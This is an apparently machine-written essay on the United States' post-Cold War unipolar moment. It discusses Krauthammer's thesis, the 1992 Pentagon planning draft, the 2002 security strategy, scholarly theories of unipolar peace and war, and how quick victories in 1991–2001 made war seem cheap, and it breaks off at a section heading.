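# America's post-Cold War unipolar moment and the costs of hegemonic overreach

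## What the unipolar moment was

The unipolar moment is the period after the Cold War in which the United States had far more military and economic capability than any other state. It began with the collapse of Soviet power between 1989 and 1991, and scholars still dispute whether it has ended. For about two decades, American governments of both parties acted on the belief that they could use this superiority to achieve political results abroad with little loss of life or money. The wars in Afghanistan and Iraq are the main evidence on whether they were right.

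The phrase comes from *The Unipolar Moment* (1990), an essay the newspaper columnist Charles Krauthammer adapted from a lecture he gave in Washington on 18 September 1990. Iraq had invaded Kuwait less than seven weeks earlier, and the Soviet Union would dissolve fifteen months after the lecture.

### One superpower left

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union each had to consider how the other would respond before using force almost anywhere. The historian Hal Brands, in the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Structure, Strategy, and American Power*, traces the end of this constraint to the 1970s, when the Soviet economy began to stall and the communist governments of Eastern Europe lost support, even as the Soviet military grew. The Reagan administration exploited these weaknesses in the 1980s. After the Berlin Wall opened in November 1989, President George H. W. Bush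 backed a reunified Germany inside NATO, the American-led alliance, and worked to reassure Britain and France. The Warsaw Pact, NATO's Soviet-led counterpart, fell apart, and the Soviet Union collapsed in December 1991. Brent Scowcroft, Bush's national security adviser, later described the United States as "standing alone at the height of power".

Military budgets suggest that the gap between the two powers opened mostly because Moscow's spending collapsed, though Brands gives American strategy a good share of the credit. *Post-Cold War US Military Expenditure in the Context of World Spending Trends* (Conetta and Knight, 1997), which relies mainly on US government estimates, puts Soviet military spending at $374 billion in 1986, slightly above the American $365 billion, and Russian spending at $97 billion in 1994. According to the United Nations' basic guide *Disarmament*, Russia in 1998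 spent a fifth of what the Soviet Union had spent ten years earlier. The United States became the only superpower while cutting its own military spending, which fell by 21 per cent between 1986 and 1994.

### What Krauthammer claimed

In 1990 most commentators expected power to spread among Japan, Germany or a united Europe, China and a diminished Soviet Union. Krauthammer thought the Gulf crisis had already refuted them. Germany and Japan were wealthy but had kept out of sight since the first shots in Kuwait, while the United States had moved troops to Saudi Arabia within days and other governments had followed. He concluded that a strong economy is necessary for great-power status but far from sufficient. He wrote that only the United States had the assets to be "a decisive player in any conflict" it chose to enter.

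He expected other powers to equal the United States in "perhaps another generation or so", which he estimated at three or four decades, or one decade if Americans ruined their economy.

His advice rested on a forecast that small states with missiles and nuclear, chemical or biological weapons would soon be able to threaten the whole world. He called them "Weapon States", took Iraq as the prototype, and named North Korea and Libya as possible successors. He proposed denying such states advanced technology, disarming by force those that acquired the weapons anyway and refused outside control, and building missile defences against the rest. He dismissed the United Nations coalition then forming in the Gulf as "pseudo-multilateralism", by which he meant a dominant power acting alone with some ships and brigades from other countries for appearance. He thought the United States should lead openly,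 "unashamedly laying down the rules of world order and being prepared to enforce them", because he believed the alternative was chaos.

Krauthammer correctly described who had power in 1990, and his was a minority view at the time. When he called the United States a decisive player, he went further and inferred from its resources that it could determine outcomes. The only support for that inference when he gave his lecture was a troop deployment, since the war over Kuwait was still four months away.

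Krauthammer (2002) was more confident twelve years later. In *The Unipolar Moment Revisited*, written after American forces had toppled Afghanistan's Taliban government within weeks, he called his old estimate of thirty or forty years "rather modest" and spoke of a unipolar era. He admitted one mistake, his prediction that American isolationism would revive. The great powers had not combined against the United States either. He now thought the only serious threats to its position were hostile states with weapons of mass destruction and a loss of will at home.

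### Unipolarity, hegemony and primacy

Krauthammer used several words for the American position almost interchangeably, but much of the later argument depends on distinguishing them. *Unipolarity* is a distribution of power in which one state has far more military and economic capability than any other. *Hegemony* is leadership that shapes what other states do, and it requires some acceptance from them as well as capability. *Primacy* is a strategy of maintaining one's own superior power and preventing the rise of a rival.

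The 1997 treaty against anti-personnel land mines shows the difference between having unmatched power, getting other states to follow, and choosing to guarantee their security. No state could match the American armed forces that year. Yet when governments met in Oslo to settle the text, Washington could not persuade them that it needed mines along the border between the two Koreas. Most of its allies signed without it, and Finland was one of the few other holdouts. On this question the United States had unipolarity without hegemony. Krauthammer defended the refusal to sign by arguing that a country which guarantees the peace in places like Korea needs weapons that Sweden or Canada can do without. But the United States had chosen that role. In 1990 Jeane Kirkpatrick, Reagan's former ambassador to the United Nations, had proposed that it give up the role, stop trying to balance power in Europe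 and Asia, and become "a normal country in a normal time". A government that took her advice would have had the same army and economy, but much less reason to hold out for the mines.

Some scholars denied that the world was unipolar, though the dispute was partly about terminology. In 1999 the political scientist Samuel Huntington called it "uni-multipolar", meaning that the superpower could block other countries' projects but needed help from other major powers to carry out its own. Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth answered in 2002, in an article that Krauthammer quotes with approval, that nobody should expect a unipolar power to achieve every goal everywhere by itself. These positions can both be true, because Brooks and Wohlforth were measuring capability while Huntington was asking about results. Policy runs into trouble when a government assumes that its lead in capability guarantees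 results.

### How large the lead was

The usual measure is share of world military spending. Conetta and Knight give figures for the years around 1990, before and after the Soviet collapse. Two later sources come from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), which compiles national military budgets. *Military expenditure* (Sköns, Perdomo and colleagues, 2004) covers 2003, the year of the Iraq invasion, and SIPRI (2026) covers 2025.

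Shares of world output are harder to compare across years. Krauthammer put the American share at 22 to 26 per cent for most of the twentieth century, including 1990. For later years, a reader can estimate it from military data by multiplying the American share of world military spending by the percentage of world output spent on armed forces, then dividing by the percentage of American output spent on them. In 2002 the United States accounted for 43 per cent of world military spending by SIPRI's count and spent 3.4 per cent of its output on defence, while the world spent 2.5 per cent, which gives an American share of world output of about 32 per cent. The corresponding figures for 2025 are 33, 3.1 and 2.5 per cent, which give a share of about 27 per cent. Because the inputs are rounded, either result could be off by a point or two.

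| | US share of world military spending | Largest other spender | US share of world output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around 1990 | 28% (1986), 34% (1994) | Soviet Union, 29% (1986); Russia, 12% (1994) | 22–26% |
| 2003 | 47% | Japan, 5% | about 32% (2002) |
| 2025 | 33% | China, 12% | about 27% |

The military lead was always much larger than the economic one. In 2003 the United States accounted for nearly half of the world's military spending and about a third of its economic output. It could do this because it devoted a larger share of its income to defence than most rich countries did. Japan, which ranked second in military spending that year, had a policy of keeping defence spending under 1 per cent of national income.

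American military spending fell by 7.5 per cent in 2025, mainly because Congress approved no new military aid for Ukraine, and SIPRI counts such aid as the donor's spending. Military Times' *Global military spending surges and reaches record high* (2026) reports that Congress has already approved more than $1 trillion for 2026. Even so, the American share of world military spending has fallen steadily since 2020. Over the decade to 2025, Chinese spending grew by 62 per cent in real terms, while American spending grew by 11 per cent.

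The table doesn't show how much the comparison depends on exchange rates. At market rates, China spent $32.8 billion in 2003, about a thirteenth of the American sum. Sköns and colleagues also give the figure at purchasing power parity, which allows for the lower price of labour and goods in China. That figure is $151 billion, which reduces the American lead to less than three to one. Purchasing power parity suits soldiers' pay and rations better than advanced aircraft, so the true ratio for 2003 probably lay somewhere between the two.

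Whether the American share of world military spending rose or fell in the 1990s depends on the data series. Conetta and Knight, who measure from 1986, find that it rose. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Trends in US Military Spending* (2014), which draws on SIPRI data, reports that it fell by six percentage points over the decade, while American spending fell by a third. The sources agree that deep cuts elsewhere, above all in Russia, kept the American position strong despite American cuts.

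Military spending comparisons have limits whichever data series is used. Conetta and Knight point out that countries differ in how well they turn money into fighting power, that some have strong allies and others have none, and that fighting far from home costs more. They consider static spending comparisons an inexact guide to capability and an even poorer guide to who will win a given conflict, since that depends on what each side is trying to do. A year's budget also doesn't show how many weapons a country already has. Russia in the 1990s spent a fraction of what the United States did but still had thousands of nuclear warheads, so the United States could not safely attack every other country even though it had no military equal.

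### Overreach and overstretch

Overreach means pursuing an aim that costs a state more than the aim is worth to it, because its leaders overestimated their power to achieve it. The word is easy to throw at any war that went badly. Four questions make it possible to test:

- What was the aim?
- What did the government expect it to cost?
- What did it cost?
- Did the government achieve the aim?

The first two answers have to come from records that predate the outcome, since governments tend to restate their aims once a war is going badly. The second also separates overreach from other bad decisions. A government that foresaw a high cost and accepted it may have chosen foolishly, but it did not misjudge its own strength. An aim has no market price, and leaders may be willing to accept higher costs than they announce. A gap between expected and actual cost is therefore evidence of overreach,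 but it is proof only when the cost far exceeded what the state had planned and the state did not get what it wanted.

In the Gulf War of 1991, the Bush administration limited its aim to what it thought it had the power to do and its partners would accept. The stated aim was to free Kuwait. The coalition did so within weeks of attacking, and the administration stopped there. Scowcroft later explained that adding the occupation of Iraq and the removal of Saddam Hussein to the aims would have driven away the Arab allies.

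Overreach differs from "imperial overstretch," a term the historian Paul Kennedy made famous in 1987 with *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers*. He argued that leading states decline when their military commitments outgrow the economy that pays for them. Overstretch concerns the sum of a state's commitments over decades, whereas a state can overreach badly in a single campaign, even in a war it can easily afford.

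Krauthammer replied to Paul Kennedy that the United States could afford its military power. He noted that it spent 5.4 per cent of its national product on defence in 1990, and had spent almost twice as much under President John F. Kennedy, when its economic power was at its height. If the economy failed, he expected the causes to be domestic: low savings, poor schools, and voters who wanted benefits without the taxes to fund them. The figures for military burden have so far supported him, at 3.4 per cent in 2002 and 3.1 in 2025. In 2002 he quoted Paul Kennedy writing of American power, "Nothing has ever existed like this disparity of power; nothing". Krauthammer called this a recantation, but in the lines he quotes Kennedy concedes the size of the American lead without giving up his theory.

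Steil and Walker, in *Can US Afford Global Military Supremacy*, treat the economic worry more like an accounting question. A country's share of world military spending can rise because its economy grows faster than others or because it spends a larger part of its income on arms, and they regard only growth as a sustainable source. This is a sensible way to look for overstretch, but it does not address overreach. Krauthammer may have been right that America could support its unipolar status, but a state that can pay for a war may still be unable to achieve its aims.

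### Timeline, 1991–2021

- **1991:** In January and February an American-led coalition drives Iraq out of Kuwait. In December the Soviet Union dissolves.
- **1992:** The press obtains a draft Pentagon planning document that makes preventing the rise of a new rival a central aim.
- **1993–94:** American forces leave Somalia after losses in Mogadishu.
- **1995:** NATO bombs Bosnian Serb forces, and the Dayton agreement ends the war in Bosnia.
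- **1998:** Al-Qaeda bombs the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania. In December the United States and Britain bomb Iraq.
- **1999:** NATO fights Serbia over Kosovo from the air.
- **2001:** Al-Qaeda attacks New York and Washington on 11 September. The United States goes to war in Afghanistan in October, and the Taliban lose power by December.
- **2002:** President George W. Bush names Iraq, Iran and North Korea an "axis of evil" in January. In October Congress authorises force against Iraq.
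- **2003:** The United States invades Iraq in March. Baghdad falls in April.
- **2007:** With Iraq in civil war, Bush sends additional troops, the "surge".
- **2011:** NATO air power helps Libyan rebels overthrow Muammar Gaddafi. American troops leave Iraq in December.
- **2014:** The jihadist group Islamic State captures Mosul, and American forces return to Iraq.
- **2020:** The United States signs a withdrawal agreement with the Taliban in Doha.
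- **2021:** The Taliban enter Kabul on 15 August. The last American troops leave Afghanistan on 30 August.

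## How having no rival affected American policy

The collapse of the Soviet Union left American leaders free to use force in places where they would once have risked a confrontation with another superpower. Around 1990, prominent people in both parties wanted the United States to do less abroad, but the administrations that followed chose primacy. A draft Pentagon document that leaked in 1992 and the National Security Strategy that President George W. Bush issued in 2002 set out their reasoning.

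### The 1992 draft

The Defense Planning Guidance is a classified paper in which the Pentagon's civilian leaders tell the armed services what to prepare for over the next several years. Officials under Dick Cheney, then secretary of defense, started work on a new one in mid-1991. The National Security Archive's *Prevent the Reemergence of a New Rival* (2008), a collection of the declassified drafts with commentary, traces its revisions. The first draft circulated that September, while the Soviet Union still existed, and its opening pages already described the United States as what "may be said to be the world's sole superpower".

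The draft that became famous went out for comment inside the Pentagon on 18 February 1992. Zalmay Khalilzad, an aide to the Pentagon officials Paul Wolfowitz and Lewis "Scooter" Libby, usually gets most of the credit for writing it. A recipient gave it to Patrick Tyler of the New York Times, who published long extracts on 8 March. Tyler wrote that his source wanted the debate about post-Cold War strategy to be public.

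The more important of the draft's two objectives was "to prevent the reemergence of a new rival" as threatening as the Soviet Union had been, according to the passage reprinted in MERIP's *One World, No Rivals* (1992). The drafters reasoned that such a rival would need the resources of a whole region, and that the United States therefore had to stop any hostile power from dominating Western Europe, East Asia, the former Soviet territory or Southwest Asia, which includes the Persian Gulf.

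The Department of Defense's draft *FY 94-99 Defense Planning Guidance Sections for Comment* (1992) explains how the United States was to keep rivals from emerging. The country was to lead well enough to convince potential competitors that they could protect their interests without seeking a larger role, and to respect the interests of other rich countries enough to discourage them from challenging it. If persuasion was not enough, it was to be able to deter competitors "from even aspiring to a larger regional or global role". The draft therefore called for the Pentagon to keep the ability to rebuild bigger forces, so that no challenger could hope to overtake the United States quickly.

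The other objective was to deal with regional conflicts. The draft Defense Planning Guidance said that the United States could not be the world's policeman and right every wrong, but that it would have "preeminent responsibility" for deciding which wrongs to address. The draft listed access to Gulf oil, the spread of missiles and weapons of mass destruction, terrorism, local wars and drug trafficking as interests that might be at stake. Any of these could count as an American security problem without a rival superpower's involvement.

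The draft demanded permanent military superiority, in the hope that American forces would be so strong that few states would challenge them. Its legible parts do not call for frequent wars, but they list many possible reasons to use those forces and leave Washington to choose among them.

### What the rewrite changed

The draft leaked during a presidential election campaign. Senator Joseph Biden, a Democrat, called it "literally a Pax Americana", and Patrick Buchanan, who was challenging President George H. W. Bush for the Republican nomination, called it a formula for endless intervention. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Cool to U.S. Sharing Its Power* (1992) reported that the draft rejected appeals from several lawmakers and foreign leaders to share power more widely. According to PBS, the White House ordered Cheney to rewrite it.

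Libby and his colleagues replaced "rival" with "hostile power" and "preeminent responsibility" with "U.S. leadership", and said more about allies. When the new draft reached the press in May, the Los Angeles Times (1992) noted that the draft stated a preference for responding to threats collectively but still treated American leadership and military strength as the driving force behind any coalition. The New York Times went further, reporting that the Pentagon had dropped the goal of blocking new superpowers.

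Internal memoranda obtained by the National Security Archive show how little had changed. On 20 March Libby told Cheney that he and Wolfowitz had found "more defensible" language on acting without allies. According to the revised text, a future president would need options for protecting critical interests when the international reaction was "sluggish, or inadequate". In May Wolfowitz assured Cheney that the draft "retains the substance you liked in the February 18th draft". Cheney published a declassified version, the Regional Defense Strategy, in January 1993, when Bush was about to leave office, and the press paid little attention.

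The Department of Defense's Regional Defense Strategy made one change that allies could welcome. The leaked draft had referred to "potential competitors" in terms that could easily include Germany and Japan. The new text described working with allies to "preclude hostile nondemocratic powers from dominating regions critical to our interests", so Germany and Japan could at least infer that they were no longer included. The aim toward governments like Iraq's remained the same.

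### Whose policy it was

Many critics of the 2003 invasion of Iraq regard the draft as an early statement of one faction's programme. Cheney, Wolfowitz, Libby and Khalilzad all returned to government under George W. Bush. The journalist James Mann, quoted by the National Security Archive, argued that the guidance supplied a rationale for US policies after 2001. The neoconservative Project for the New American Century discussed the guidance in a 2000 report to which Libby and Wolfowitz contributed.

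However, officials well outside this circle had been saying similar things since before the Soviet Union fell. The elder Bush's National Security Strategy of 1990 declared that the "pivotal responsibility" for keeping the international balance stable still belonged to the United States. General Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, designed a military with about a quarter fewer people. He called it the Base Force because he thought the country "dare not go" below that level if it wanted to keep its position. In January 1992, a month before the notorious draft, the Joint Chiefs completed a paper that said the United States must be able to prevent any adversary from competing with it militarily.

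Civilian officials outside the Pentagon mostly objected to the draft's tone. State Department officials complained anonymously that the draft would antagonise rising powers such as India, and Scowcroft later called it "arrogant". Yet his own White House staff approved the revised version with minor edits. Bush, who said publicly that he had not read the leaked draft, wrote to his aides that month that the United States "must remain the active leader of the entire world".

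Bill Clinton's record is a better test because he had an incentive to reject the whole approach. During his campaign, he promised to cut military spending by a third over five years, and George Stephanopoulos, a senior campaign figure, dismissed the draft as "an excuse for big budgets". In office, Clinton reduced the military budget somewhat, but his Pentagon decided that it needed forces able to win two regional wars at nearly the same time, partly to discourage any major power from trying to compete. In September 1993 his national security adviser, Anthony Lake, called the United States the era's "dominant power" and said it should act with others where that advanced its interests and alone where that suited its purpose. In 1996, when China tried to intimidate Taiwan with missile tests, Clinton sent two aircraft carrier groups to the area.

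So most of the foreign policy establishment chose primacy, even if a small group wrote the bluntest version of it. They agreed on keeping the American lead, but much less on when to fight. The elder Bush refused to intervene in Yugoslavia in 1991, writing in his diary that he did not want "to put a dog in this fight". Powell wanted to use force only where the United States could win decisively and leave. Wolfowitz himself warned in 1991 that the public's support for the Gulf War was not unlimited permission to use force around the world.

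The released drafts do not openly propose attacking a country to remove a possible future threat, but censors have deleted a good deal of text. The National Security Archive notes that a surviving phrase about "disarming capabilities" appears next to deleted text that may have discussed strikes on other countries' weapons programmes.

### The 2002 strategy

By September 2002, a year after the attacks on New York and Washington, the US government was willing to say publicly that it had no rival. The White House's *The National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (2002), issued while the George W. Bush administration was making its case against Iraq, claims in its first sentence of policy that the United States has unequalled strength and influence. It then argues that the main danger has changed and that America is now "threatened less by conquering states than we are by failing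 ones".

The government argued that an enemy had once needed a large army and an industrial economy to hurt the United States, but terrorists could now do it for less than the price of a tank and were trying to get weapons of mass destruction. It considered waiting for such an attack reckless, so it would act against emerging threats "before they are fully formed". It would look for international support but would "not hesitate to act alone".

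The strategy calls this acting "preemptively". Pre-emption normally means striking an enemy who is about to attack, whereas a preventive war is meant to stop a threat that may arise later. Acting against a danger that has not yet fully formed is much closer to prevention. A country with no military equal rarely faces an imminent attack, but its officials can imagine future threats almost anywhere. If they accept prevention as grounds for war, they have many more possible wars to consider, and intelligence about weapons that may exist in a few years is usually poor.

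Much of the 2002 National Security Strategy is conciliatory. Bush wrote that the great powers were now on the same side and that "no nation can build a safer, better world alone". Condoleezza Rice, his national security adviser, linked this to American superiority, saying in a remark that The Globalist's *U.S. National Security New Challenges* reprints that sufficient American strength could "dissuade military competition" and channel the great powers' rivalry into other areas. Cheney's staff had made nearly the same argument ten years earlier. The part about weak states was new. PBS NewsHour's *White House Sends National Security Strategy to Congress* (2002) reported at once that the strategy would support the campaign for possible military action to remove Saddam Hussein.

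The American lead was already huge in 1992, so it cannot by itself explain the change. The attacks of 11 September gave the administration a new fear and a public willing to fight. The lack of a rival removed one of the strongest reasons for caution, though it was not itself among the mixed motives for invading Iraq. If the Soviet Union had still existed and been able to protect Baghdad, Bush would have had to weigh the risk of a much larger war.

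### Ikenberry's alternative

In *After Victory* (2001), the political scientist John Ikenberry studied how the winners of major wars rebuilt international order. A winner can dominate weaker states or leave them to themselves, but Ikenberry was most interested in winners that used their lead in another way, by building institutions whose rules limited their own power along with everyone else's.

Ikenberry thought a victorious state could have selfish reasons to limit its own power. Its advantage is temporary, so it gains by setting rules while it is strong that will still favour it when it is weaker. Other states worry that it will dominate or abandon them. If it agrees to consult them and stay within known limits, they have less to fear and less reason to resist. The victor gives up some freedom of action but gains their consent, and ruling by consent takes less effort than ruling by force.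 Ikenberry believed that democracies could make such promises more credibly because their partners can follow the domestic debate and lobby in it. His main example was the American-led settlement after 1945, including NATO.

The Gulf War suggests how much other countries' consent was worth to the United States. Bush sought United Nations authorisation and kept the war's aim narrow. Twenty-seven countries provided forces, and the coalition partners contributed $53.8 billion in money and goods towards American costs of $61.1 billion. Saddam's seizure of Kuwait was unusually easy to condemn, so the United States could hardly expect the same generosity in other campaigns.

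American governments kept part of Ikenberry's approach. They maintained the alliances and even enlarged NATO, and the 1992 draft's advice about respecting the interests of rich countries was consistent with his book. But they did not accept binding limits on American power. Allies could expect to be heard, but both the revised guidance and the 2002 strategy left Washington free to decide for itself when collective action had failed and then act on its own.

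Self-binding rules are least able to restrain a state when it is strongest, which is when weaker states most need them. It is also unclear how much they would have helped with the countries the United States fought. Ikenberry's bargain worked best among wealthy democracies that already trusted Washington to some degree. Iraq and Serbia were outside it, and American restraint within NATO gave them little reason to feel safe.

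### Wohlforth's case that a large lead favours peace

In his 1999 article "The Stability of a Unipolar World", William Wohlforth challenged the common view that other powers would soon catch up with the United States. He also argued that the American lead made war less likely while it lasted.

Great powers had often fought over which of them would lead. Wohlforth thought the American advantage was now too great for any state to begin such a contest, because the challenger would have to defeat the United States in a war or a long rivalry. He wrote, "Two states measured up in 1990. One is gone." Major powers also had less reason to arm against each other, since the United States had the means and the motive to maintain alliances that settled their local quarrels. Weaker states would mostly side with the leader, because opposing it would do them too much harm and everyone could guess who would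 win.

Wohlforth's claim that the unipolar system was peaceful applied mainly to the strongest states, and it depended on the United States staying involved. He wrote that American power mattered only to the degree that the country was engaged, and he expected it to be most engaged in relations among the major powers. He was less confident that peace would hold in rivalries between regional powers, or between a second-tier state and a smaller one without close American ties.

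### Minor powers without a protector

In *Unrest Assured*, an article from the winter of 2011–12, the political scientist Nuno Monteiro accepted that war between great powers was impossible while there was only one, and asked what would happen to other states.

Monteiro defines a minor power as a state too weak to deter the leading state. A major power can deter the leading state because it has a plausible chance of avoiding defeat in an all-out defensive war. In practice, he counts countries with nuclear weapons, including North Korea, as major powers. Iraq and Serbia were minor powers by this test, and Japan is one despite its wealth.

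During the Cold War, a small state that quarrelled with one superpower could look to the other for help. This was dangerous because it could turn a local dispute into a global one, which also made both superpowers careful. With only one superpower left, a small state that falls out with it has nobody to turn to. Other major powers can offer sympathy, but they have little ability to project force and little reason to risk their own good relations with Washington. After Iraq lost the Gulf War, its foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, complained, "We don't have a patron anymore". Serbia hoped that Russia would stop the NATO bombing in 1999, but Russia ended up pressing Serbia to accept NATO's terms.

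Most minor powers accommodate the leader, as Wohlforth would expect, but Monteiro argues that some find accommodation too dangerous or too unpleasant. The leader is often allied with their old enemies, so they may gain little from the existing order. Governments that dislike their situation enough will take large risks to change it. Japan attacked the United States in 1941, and Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in 1973, although all three knew that their opponents were stronger.

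A minor power that refuses to accommodate will try to make itself harder to attack, ideally by acquiring nuclear weapons. The leading state has good reasons to object, since a nuclear-armed opponent would be almost impossible to coerce or overthrow, and its neighbours might want such weapons too. So the leader demands that the minor power stop. Giving in would certainly cost the minor power the protection it wanted, so it may refuse even though it would probably lose a war. The leader may then attack before the weapons are ready. Monteiro also describes a simpler route to war, in which a minor power makes a small gain because it misjudges what the leader will tolerate. He explains Iraq's invasion of Kuwait this way.

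How likely all this is depends on what the leading state is trying to do. Monteiro distinguishes three strategies by their attitude to borders, alignments and the distribution of power:

- **Defensive dominance:** the leader tries to keep all of these as they are.
- **Offensive dominance:** the leader tries to change at least one of them in its own favour.
- **Disengagement:** the leader stops trying to control any of them outside its own region.

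He thinks a new sole superpower will probably choose some form of dominance, because it inherits alliances and will be tempted to remake the world while nobody can stop it. In his account, the United States practised defensive dominance almost everywhere from 1990 to 2001, apart from Africa, which it largely left after Somalia. It then practised offensive dominance in the Middle East until about 2005. He classes primacy as offensive dominance because he uses the word for a more aggressive policy than keeping one's lead.

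Offensive dominance threatens minor powers directly, but defensive dominance can also lead to war, because minor powers cannot know whether a superpower satisfied with the status quo will stay satisfied, and they have no ally to protect them if it does not. The Iraqi government would have had trouble judging American intentions from the 1992 draft of the Defense Planning Guidance. Keeping hostile powers from dominating the Gulf was a defensive aim, but encouraging "the spread of democratic forms of government" could have sounded like a plan to replace the regime.

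Monteiro argues that disengagement would spare the leading state these wars only if it were complete. The state would have to end its alliances and bring its troops home from every distant region, because minor powers elsewhere would not trust a partial withdrawal. Other states would then be freer to fight each other. He acknowledges that nobody can test this argument, since the United States has never disengaged completely.

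Monteiro's argument about wars among other states is also weak. He points out that nuclear-armed India and Pakistan fought over the Kargil area of Kashmir in 1999 while the United States was busy in Kosovo. But he concedes in a footnote that Pakistan had begun planning such an operation years earlier. The fighting also wound down after Clinton demanded that Pakistan withdraw, which is the sort of management Wohlforth had in mind.

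### Why the aims of an unchecked state expand

Monteiro explains why a minor power might resist American demands. Robert Jervis, who wrote several essays about the Bush administration and unipolarity in the 2000s, was more concerned with why those demands grow. He argued that a state tends to define its interests more widely as it becomes able to pursue more of them. A state with no equal doesn't have to reserve its strength for a rival, as two evenly matched superpowers do, so it can concern itself with how a distant country is governed. Its leaders' beliefs also have more influence over policy because there are fewer outside threats they have to respond to.

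Jervis thought that power also creates new fears. A state with commitments everywhere has more to lose, and its leaders see more threats. They know their advantage may not last, so they may want to deal with a possible enemy while they still can. Leaders can grow more anxious even as their state becomes safer from conquest, which would explain how the 2002 strategy could describe both unequalled strength and grave danger within a few pages.

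American policy in the Gulf fits this pattern. Before 1990 the United States kept a light military presence in the region and relied on forces further away. It won the war over Kuwait in 1991, but Saddam Hussein stayed in power, and Washington kept substantial forces nearby to contain him. That April, President George H. W. Bush told European officials that Saddam was "sanctioned forever". The war had a strictly limited aim, but it left the United States with an open-ended commitment. In 2003 his son's administration presented its invasion of Iraq partly as a way out of this problem.

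But American aims did not expand everywhere. George H. W. Bush stayed out of Yugoslavia as it broke up, and Clinton withdrew from Somalia after American soldiers were killed there. Both decisions would be hard to explain if the absence of a rival automatically made a government more ambitious. Jervis's argument better explains what a government is free to do, while its ambitions need another cause, such as ideology or a shock like the 11 September attacks.

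### Counting the wars

To see whether unipolarity has been peaceful, Monteiro compared it with earlier periods using the Correlates of War dataset, a standard list of interstate wars since 1816. His unit is the "great-power year", one great power for one year, so the Cold War's two superpowers produce 88 in 44 years. For the years since 1990, he counts only the United States as a great power. The last row of the table is recalculated from his figures by calendar year and assumes that he counts each war once.

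| | 1816–1945 (several great powers) | 1946–1989 (two) | 1990–2011 (one) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great-power years | 791 | 88 | 22 |
| Great-power years at war | 143 (18%) | 14 (16%) | 13 (59%) |
| Wars involving a great power | 33 | 3 | 4 |
| Wars per 100 great-power years | 4.2 | 3.4 | 18.2 |
| Wars per 100 calendar years | 25 | 7 | 18 |

Monteiro calculates that the United States was at war in 59 per cent of the years in roughly the first two decades after the Cold War. It fought in Kuwait in 1991, Kosovo in 1999, Afghanistan from 2001 and Iraq from 2003 to 2010. Those two decades made up less than a tenth of American history but accounted for more than a quarter of the country's years at war.

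That figure depends heavily on when a war is considered over. Afghanistan and Iraq account for eleven of the thirteen years, and in most of those years American troops were fighting insurgents after the enemy government had fallen. If each war were counted only until the opposing government fell or accepted terms, the United States would have been at war in four of the twenty-two years, or 18 per cent, the same share as for the great powers before 1945. American fighting in Korea and Vietnam accounts for nearly all of the fourteen years in the Cold War total, so that total must have left out the Soviet war in Afghanistan. Adding that decade of war would raise the Cold War share from 16 per cent to about 27.

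The longer count is a better measure of how much fighting the United States did, since soldiers in Iraq in 2006 were at war. The shorter count is closer to what Monteiro's theory predicts, which is how often the leading state attacks a weaker one.

The comparison also depends on whether wars per year are counted for each great power or for the world as a whole. The average great power before 1945 began or joined wars much less often than the United States did after 1990. But there were several great powers then, so a war involving at least one broke out about every four years, compared with every five or six under unipolarity. Monteiro also gives Kosovo the same weight as either world war in his figures. He notes that some scholars find recent wars less deadly, but doubts anyone can say how much of this is due to unipolarity.

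Monteiro's four wars do not include smaller uses of force, such as the American mission in Somalia, the bombing of Bosnian Serb forces in 1995 and the strikes on Iraq in 1998. The Military Intervention Project, a dataset by the political scientists Sidita Kushi and Monica Duffy Toft, covers American interventions since 1776 and includes threats and displays of force as well as combat. It also shows more interventions after the Cold War than the length of the period would suggest. But a simple total counts sending ships towards Taiwan the same as invading Iraq. There are also far more independent states today than in the nineteenth century, and so more places to intervene.

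Counts of America's wars cannot establish that the lack of a rival caused them, because they cover only four wars in one unipolar period. Monteiro himself says the period is too short to test his theory. The war in Afghanistan fits the theory least well, since it followed a terrorist attack on American territory, and most great powers would probably have retaliated.

The counts are still useful for comparing Monteiro's argument with Wohlforth's, because much of what the two men claim can be true at once. Wohlforth said that a large enough lead would prevent wars among great powers, and there were none. The United States did fight minor powers, as Monteiro said the leading state would. They disagree about whether weak states will give way when the odds are hopeless. Most did, but Iraq and Serbia refused American demands that they had little chance of resisting by force.

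## How quick victories made war look cheap

Between 1991 and 2001 the United States and its partners defeated Iraq, Serbia and the Taliban. Each campaign took less than three months and killed far fewer Americans than pessimists had predicted. Officials who wanted to invade Iraq in 2003 could point to this run of successes, and many expected another. But the campaigns only showed that American forces could beat weak armies quickly and with few American deaths. The United States had not tried to govern a large country with its own troops in any of them.

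### Three short campaigns

Before the Gulf War, Les Aspin, who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, said its outcome would determine whether Americans "can or cannot still call on force to achieve our goals abroad" (quoted in MERIP's *New Enemies for a New World Order*, 1992).

In the 1991 Gulf War, the coalition bombed Iraqi forces for more than five weeks, then attacked on the ground and won in about a hundred hours. The defence analyst Stephen Biddle (1996), in *Victory Misunderstood*, counts 795,000 coalition troops and 240 deaths. That is fewer than one death per 3,000 soldiers, less than a tenth of Israel's rate in the Six-Day War of 1967. Every published forecast of casualties had been too high, the closest by a factor of three and most by more than ten. The war also cost the United States little, because its partners paid most of the bill. It freed Kuwait but did not settle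 the conflict with Saddam Hussein, who crushed Shi'ite and Kurdish uprisings that spring. American aircraft were still patrolling over Iraq twelve years later.

In March 1999 NATO began bombing Serbia to stop its campaign against the Albanian majority in Kosovo. American officials hoped that the Serbian leader, Slobodan Milošević, would give way within days. He held out for 78 days, while his forces drove more than 800,000 Albanians out of the province. NATO sent no ground troops into the fight and lost nobody to enemy fire, although two American soldiers died in a helicopter accident in Albania. Serbia then withdrew and tens of thousands of peacekeepers moved in, but the settlement left open whether Kosovo would become independent. *Reconstructing Iraq* (Crane and Terrill, 2003), a study for the US Army War College, reports that eighteen months later American soldiers there were still patrolling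 with armoured vehicles and running detention centres.

The Afghan campaign used even fewer Americans. From October 2001, a few hundred special forces soldiers and CIA officers directed air strikes in support of Afghan militias that were already fighting the Taliban. Kabul fell on 13 November, and the Taliban gave up Kandahar, their last major city, on 7 December. About a dozen Americans had died by the end of the year. But Osama bin Laden escaped, most of the Taliban's leaders survived, and the new political settlement excluded the Taliban.

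Local allies did much of the ground fighting in Afghanistan and some of it in the Balkans. The historian Carter Malkasian, in *Long-term Implications of Gulf War on US Strategy and Concepts*, notes that substantial Bosnian and Kosovar forces operated on the ground while NATO bombed. Even so, the belief that the United States could get its way largely through air power persisted. Few people treated the American losses in Mogadishu in 1993 as evidence that air power and technology had limits.

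### A revolution in military affairs

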